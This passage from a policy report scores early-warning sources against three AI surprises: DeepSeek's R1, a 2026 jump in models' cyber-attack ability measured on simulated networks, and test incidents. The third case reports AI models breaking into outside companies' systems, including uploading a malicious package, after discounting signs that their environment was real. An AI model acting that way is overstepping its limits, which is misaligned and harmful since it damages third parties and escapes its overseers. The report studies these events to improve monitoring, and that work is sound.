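probability × damage prevented > cost of acting

which here means any probability above 10%. Even a warning with a 30% chance of being right would justify the updates. If the action were to disconnect hospitals from the internet at a cost of €18 million, the ministry would need to be more than 90% sure, and this notice wouldn't be enough.

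The monitor should send the notice to a named official who has agreed in advance to reply within, say, five working days, stating what the ministry will do or why it will do nothing. If that official does not reply in time, the monitor should contact a second official, also agreed on beforehand.

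## Checking who warned first: three cases from 2025 and 2026

A ministry that has paid for warnings for a few years will want to know which sources to keep. After a surprise, almost every monitor can find something in its archive that seems to have predicted it. Comparing monitors fairly therefore requires setting a scoring rule before looking at the evidence.

### The scoring rule

1. *Event.* The scorer first names the event and its date.
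2. *Date.* Only statements that provably existed before the event count. An article published afterwards about the signs counts for nothing, however good it is.
3. *Lead time.* The scorer counts it in days.
4. *Precision.* A statement gets one mark for naming the ability, one for naming who would have it, and one for saying when.
5. *Audience.* The scorer notes who could read the statement at the time, since a warning to subscribers doesn't help a hospital.
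6. *False alarms.* The scorer counts similar statements by the same body that didn't come true.

The second and sixth rules guard against two common errors. Hindsight bias makes the signs of an event look clearer once people know it happened. Selection bias arises when a reviewer starts with a surprise and works backwards, finding the signs that came before it but missing the many identical signs that weren't followed by a surprise.

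### Case 1: DeepSeek's R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 for free on 20 January 2025. Epoch AI judged it on par with OpenAI's o1 on benchmarks. OpenAI had announced o1 in September 2024, so DeepSeek had caught up in about four months.

The ability wasn't new. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeek Debates* that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month earlier, and that it beat R1 on the three benchmarks Google reported. People were surprised mainly by who had such a model and who could now download one.

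It was still a large surprise in Washington. On 13 January the Commerce Department had published rules to control the spread of advanced AI around the world. Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025), in *Silent Saboteurs*, describe American policy as swinging from extreme confidence to self-doubt within that week. Investors reacted more slowly, and American technology shares plunged on Monday 27 January, a week after R1 became available for anyone to download.

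SemiAnalysis gave the earliest warning that scores. On 7 May 2024, the day after DeepSeek released its V2 model, Patel and Nishball (2024) wrote in *OpenAI Is Doomed?* that Chinese companies were now competitive. They reported that V2 was better than Meta's Llama 3 70B, cheaper to run, and trained with a fifth of the computing power. This part of the article was free to read and appeared 258 days before R1. It named DeepSeek but did not mention reasoning or give dates.

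Others noticed DeepSeek that summer. In an opinion piece for Institutional Investor, Calvello lists reports by Bloomberg and the *Financial Times* from mid-2024. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the 2021 proposal for government monitoring, had said by July that Chinese models would matter as much as drones and electric cars. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates an interview with DeepSeek's founder that includes his remark.

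DeepSeek itself gave the most precise notice, which identified both the ability and the company. In November 2024 it released R1-Lite-Preview, which Dataconomy (2024) reported on 21 November, 60 days before R1 was released. Anyone could send it up to 50 messages a day, and DeepSeek said it rivalled OpenAI's o1-preview.

ChinaTalk called DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch" at least 20 days before R1's full release on 20 January. ArnoldIT's *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (2024) quoted the ChinaTalk article on 31 December, so ChinaTalk must have meant the preview when it wrote that DeepSeek's "latest R1 model" beat o1.

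These statements weren't independent. ChinaTalk's claim about performance matched DeepSeek's own announcement, and its estimate of how many chips DeepSeek had came from Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis. According to Stratechery, Patel had posted in November that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. That was potentially the most useful claim for officials about to rely on chip controls, but outsiders couldn't check it.

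In November 2024, TIME reported Epoch AI's finding that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. Someone who applied that lag to o1 would have expected an open rival around September 2025, eight months after R1 was released. Epoch AI was describing the past, and its estimate may have been right on average, but *How far behind are open models?* later found that the gap was at its smallest around the time of R1.

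| Statement | Days before R1 | Precision (out of 3) | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Nishball on V2 | 258 | 1: the company | Anyone, in the free part of a specialist newsletter |
| ASPI's research tracker, August 2024 update | 142–172 | 1: the country | Public |
| Patel on DeepSeek's chips | 51–80 | 1: the company | Public, on X |
| DeepSeek's preview | About 60 | 2: the ability and the company | Public |
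| ChinaTalk | At least 20 | 2: the ability and the company | Newsletter readers |
| US intelligence agencies | Unknown | Unknown | Officials, if anyone |

Nobody in the table is credited with predicting the timing. The table also omits the number of false alarms, because counting them would mean reading everything these bodies wrote about other companies. Patel and Nishball also predicted that Meta's largest Llama 3 model would match GPT-4, and TIME's report suggests it did. Two good predictions in one article are encouraging, but they aren't enough to establish an error rate.

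#### Claims made afterwards

After 20 January, many more people said that the signs had been there. Patel and colleagues wrote on 31 January that SemiAnalysis had been talking about DeepSeek for months, and its archive supports that claim. Other claims are weaker under the rule.

ASPI claimed in The Strategist that it had foreseen the advance. Its tracker appears in the table because the data behind that claim did exist beforehand. But the same tracker put China ahead of the United States in 57 of 64 technologies (89%), so ASPI could have made the same claim about almost any Chinese breakthrough.

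The Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next 'DeepSeek Event'* names signs that, in retrospect, should have served as early indicators. One is that the Chinese government had certified High-Flyer, the hedge fund group behind DeepSeek, as a "high-tech enterprise". In 2023, 13,191 companies in Zhejiang province had that certificate. High-Flyer also had a local award for innovative smaller firms, which went to 1,273 others. An analyst looking for companies with both could have had more than a thousand to follow in that province alone.

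Zegart and Johnston's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (April 2025) covers the careers of 211 DeepSeek researchers. More than half of those with known careers had only ever trained and worked at Chinese institutions. This could become a useful indicator, because an analyst could have collected most of the same data in December 2024 from DeepSeek's earlier papers. But Zegart and Johnston compared DeepSeek's team with OpenAI's, not with those of Chinese laboratories that fell behind. If those laboratories had equally home-grown staff, the indicator wouldn't have singled out DeepSeek.

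#### What the agencies knew

The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* mentions reports that some Pentagon employees had used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024. Yet senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said DeepSeek's models surprised them. The article infers that the intelligence agencies hadn't gone beyond initial research to provide a warning.

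That is plausible, but the evidence is thin, so the fair mark for the agencies is "unknown" rather than zero. An agency could have sent a classified warning that nobody read, and officials who ignored one would have good reason to say they were surprised. Employees trying a chatbot doesn't count as a warning either.

### Case 2: the jump in cyber ability

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Six days later AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model was the first to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

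#### What the trend showed

AISI had published a trend that pointed in this direction. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out 110 days before Anthropic's announcement, on 18 December 2025 according to Hyperight's *AI Security Institute Reveals Most Advanced AI Now Surpasses PhD Experts*. AISI found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. It called this an upper bound, so the true doubling time could be shorter, and told readers not to treat the report as a forecast. The report gets one precision mark, for naming the ability.

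By February 2026 AISI had estimated a shorter doubling time of 4.7 months, but only internally. It later published the figure in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, dates to 13 May. That was 36 days after Anthropic's announcement. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, it grows 5.9-fold in a year, compared with 2.8-fold if it doubles every eight months.

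Officials may have heard the new estimate in February, but everyone else relied on the old one for at least ten weeks. If AISI had published the new estimate by the end of February, the public would have had it at least 38 days before Mythos Preview.

The jump was larger than even the faster rate implied. By mid-2025, models could complete cyber tasks that take an expert a little over an hour. Starting from one hour, doubling every eight months gives about 2.5 hours by mid-May 2026, and doubling every 4.7 months gives about 4.6 hours. By then, Mythos Preview was solving all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt. The comparison is rough, because AISI had changed how it timed the tasks and there were only six of them, but the gap is too large to be explained by rounding.

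Results on AISI's simulated networks were similar. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a fixed budget of 10 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones, one of these networks, rose from 1.7 to 9.8. At that rate, the remaining 22 steps would have taken four more years.

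That forecast would have failed partly because it used a small token budget. Models did better with more tokens, and the best single run had already reached 22 steps. An attacker needs to succeed only once, so a monitor that wants early warning should follow the best run at the largest token budget it can run. It should also follow the average at a fixed budget, which is better for comparing models.

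#### What the developer added

AISI's trend showed that cyber ability was growing fast, and Anthropic then announced a sudden jump. Anthropic's lead time is zero by definition if it is measured to its own announcement. For defenders, it is more useful to measure to the date when other companies' models reach the same level. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to be about as capable. AISI had those results by 13 May, so defenders had at most 36 days between Anthropic's announcement and a comparable model from a second developer.

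When a company warns about its own product, the warning also advertises it. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the complaint that Anthropic had exaggerated those capabilities. Some sceptics pointed to GPT-5.5's similar scores, but a second model at that level increases the danger. AISI's quick test was valuable because officials didn't have to rely on Anthropic's word for long.

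The US government responded with the Treasury's meeting with bank chiefs and then the June order on testing. In Britain, AISI used its April results to urge organisations to install security updates, control access and keep proper logs. That advice did not depend on Mythos, so AISI could have given it in December based on its trend.

#### The December result

AISI then spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates a research company's network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

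On 1 December AISI reported that two models had already cracked its hardened cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a run as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test, and no security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Unlike most company networks, this one had no cloud services. These conditions weaken any claim that the models could break into a real, well-defended company. They matter less to the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed the same test.

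AISI's forecast was therefore wrong, as earlier ones had been that year. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* quotes AISI as saying that cyber progress in 2026 had outpaced its forecasts, even though AISI kept revising them upwards. An institute that repeatedly makes the same kind of error can correct for it. If its last three forecasts all underestimated the speed of progress, its next one should give a range that extends well beyond the trend.

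OpenAI had again given the more specific notice. Before releasing Astra, it announced that the model might reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that tests models, also reported a sharp rise in success on the firm's hard challenges, from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for Astra, though neither model solved any in the top category.

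AISI published its result on Zero Energy about three months after GPT-6 Astra came out in September. The result was more informative for defenders than OpenAI's notice, because AISI described what the models did against a realistic network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded the same day, advising organisations to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

The December announcement also included a warning that people can check later. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports the AI Security Institute's (AISI) view that open-weight models may reach comparable ability in 2027. If they follow GPT-6 Astra by four to seven months, as recent estimates of the cyber lag suggest, they will do so between January and April. AISI had cautioned that its measurements of the lag up to February didn't show whether open models would match the later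 jumps. The warning therefore deserves credit for timing, but a range of months would let hospitals plan.

### Case 3: AI models break out of tests

Between July and September 2026, four developers disclosed or confirmed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests. The case scored here is the first one made public, in which agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face.

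| When the public learned | Developer | What it disclosed or confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face |
| 30 July to 9 September | Anthropic | Four incidents involving Claude models |
| August | Meta | A model entered another company's systems |
| September | Google | Gemini entered the systems of three companies |

The last two rows come from CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). OpenAI later said that Astra wasn't the model that exploited Hugging Face.

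#### Who noticed, and how long it took

Only the AI developers and the owners of the affected systems had a good chance of noticing the intrusions first. A developer has the record of what its model did, while an owner can see the intrusion but may not know that an AI caused it. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Staff who believed a test was cut off from the internet had little reason to look for victims.

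The dates in the table show only when the public found out. To calculate a delay, a reviewer also needs the date of each break-in, the date someone at the company noticed it, and the date the company told the victim. Those dates show whether the company was slow to notice, and needs better monitoring, or slow to tell the victim, and needs a rule about disclosure. Anthropic's disclosures alone stretched over 41 days, so a regulator who acted on the first would have underestimated the problem.

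It matters whether Meta's and Google's break-ins happened before or after July. If they happened before, the companies may have found them by searching old records once OpenAI's case was public, which would be a sensible response to a warning. If they happened after, the companies failed to act in time on the warning from OpenAI's case.

#### What outsiders could have known

Outsiders had published evidence about the ability but not about the risk from developers' tests. AISI's December 2025 report found that models' success at copying themselves in its tests had risen from 5% to 60% in two years, though there was no evidence yet that they tried it unprompted. AISI's April evaluation showed that Mythos Preview could attack a weak network when people directed it and gave it access. Neither report suggested that a developer's own test might accidentally give a model that access. The outsiders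 therefore get a mark for warning about the ability, but none for saying who or when.

A few traces were visible from outside. In one of the Anthropic incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. A security team could have found it there, but would probably have assumed that a person had uploaded it. Developers could run their tests from internet addresses that they publish, along with a telephone number that someone answers at all hours, so that a victim could report an intrusion to the right company within minutes.

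The companies should have been able to spot the break-ins fairly easily. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, and judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A reviewer who read the records during the tests, rather than weeks later, would have had a good chance of stopping the break-ins. An outside evaluator could have done the same, but only if its agreement covered the company's test systems as well as its models.

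The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government tester, also reported unauthorised actions by agents in its own cyber tests, and it announced security changes on 1 October. The later setup error in Zero Energy put no outside system at risk, because AISI ran all of those tests with the internet off, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

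### Comparing the forms

The table classifies each organisation by the work it did in the case. AISI therefore counts as an observatory, SemiAnalysis as a contracted analyst with many clients, and ChinaTalk as a think tank. The developer has its own row because it gave the most specific notice in the first two cases.

| Form | DeepSeek's R1 | Cyber jump of April 2026 | Break-ins during tests |
|---|---|---|---|
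| Passive collector | None found | None found | None found |
| Observatory | Epoch AI's lag implied a date eight months too late | AISI: 110 days; ability only | AISI: about seven months; ability only |
| Think tank | ASPI: about five months; country only. ChinaTalk: at least 20 days; ability and company | RAND rehearsed a cyber surprise in 2025, but said it wasn't predicting one | None found |
| Contracted analyst | SemiAnalysis: 258 days; company only | None found | None found |
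| Developer | DeepSeek: about 60 days; ability and company | Anthropic: on the day; at most 36 days before a rival matched it | OpenAI: after the event |

"None found" doesn't prove that no such body gave a warning. Evaluators with inside access may have warned a developer privately, and their agreements may have kept them from telling anyone else. Passive collectors could hardly have given a warning in the first two cases, because they record incidents and a new model isn't an incident.

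The earliest warnings were also the vaguest. SemiAnalysis spotted a strong company more than eight months ahead, but a minister who read the article in May 2024 wouldn't have known what to do. DeepSeek's preview was much more specific and gave about two months' notice. This pattern is partly unavoidable, because details become available only as an event approaches. It also suggests using the sources in sequence. A vague early warning can justify assigning someone to follow a company, and that person can then recognise the specific notice when it comes.

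Access to unreleased models mattered less for R1 than for Mythos. Anyone who read Chinese technology news could follow DeepSeek's progress, but outsiders couldn't see the jump to Mythos until Anthropic announced it.

Three cases are too few to show that one form of organisation generally warns earlier. If all five kinds of body in the table were equally good and luck alone decided which warned first, one of them would still come first in at least two of the three cases 52% of the time, so a funder would learn almost nothing from that result.

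The choice of cases also affects the result. All three became famous because they surprised people, so they leave out warnings that worked and false alarms. Two of the three are about hacking, which AISI measures unusually closely. Cases about drug design or fraud might have favoured other bodies.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would begin before the events. Someone with no stake in the result would list possible capability changes, such as an open-weight model that solves Zero Energy, and each quarter ask every monitor for a probability and a range of dates for each change. The list should include changes that probably won't happen, because otherwise a body that always predicts rapid progress will look accurate.

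Monitors that must keep a warning secret could still take part by publishing a short code computed from its text. Nobody can work out the text from the code, and it is practically impossible to write a different text that produces the same code. Once secrecy is no longer needed, the monitor releases the text, and anyone can check that it existed when the code was published. An intelligence agency that can never release the text could let an auditor with security clearance score it and publish the total. Both methods would fill some of the gaps in the record of agencies and evaluators.

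The scorer would also have to record each monitor's access, staff and budget. An evaluator with 50 people inside four companies should outscore a newsletter with two writers, but a funder needs to know whether the margin justifies the cost. The scorer should also trace each warning to its first source, so that ChinaTalk, for example, doesn't get full credit for repeating DeepSeek's figures.

The number of events needed to tell which of two forms warns first more often depends on how large the difference is. Suppose the scorer wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and no more than a 5% chance of mistaking luck for one. About 20 events are enough if the better form warns first 80% of the time, but nearly 200 are needed if it does so only 60% of the time. Events that come from the same jump, such as several test records broken by one new model, should count as one.

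At five large changes a year, collecting even 20 events would take four years. The scorer could reach 20 sooner by including smaller changes, such as the month in which an open-weight model first completes The Last Ones. These matter less to a minister, but a monitor that can't predict them is unlikely to do better with the large ones.
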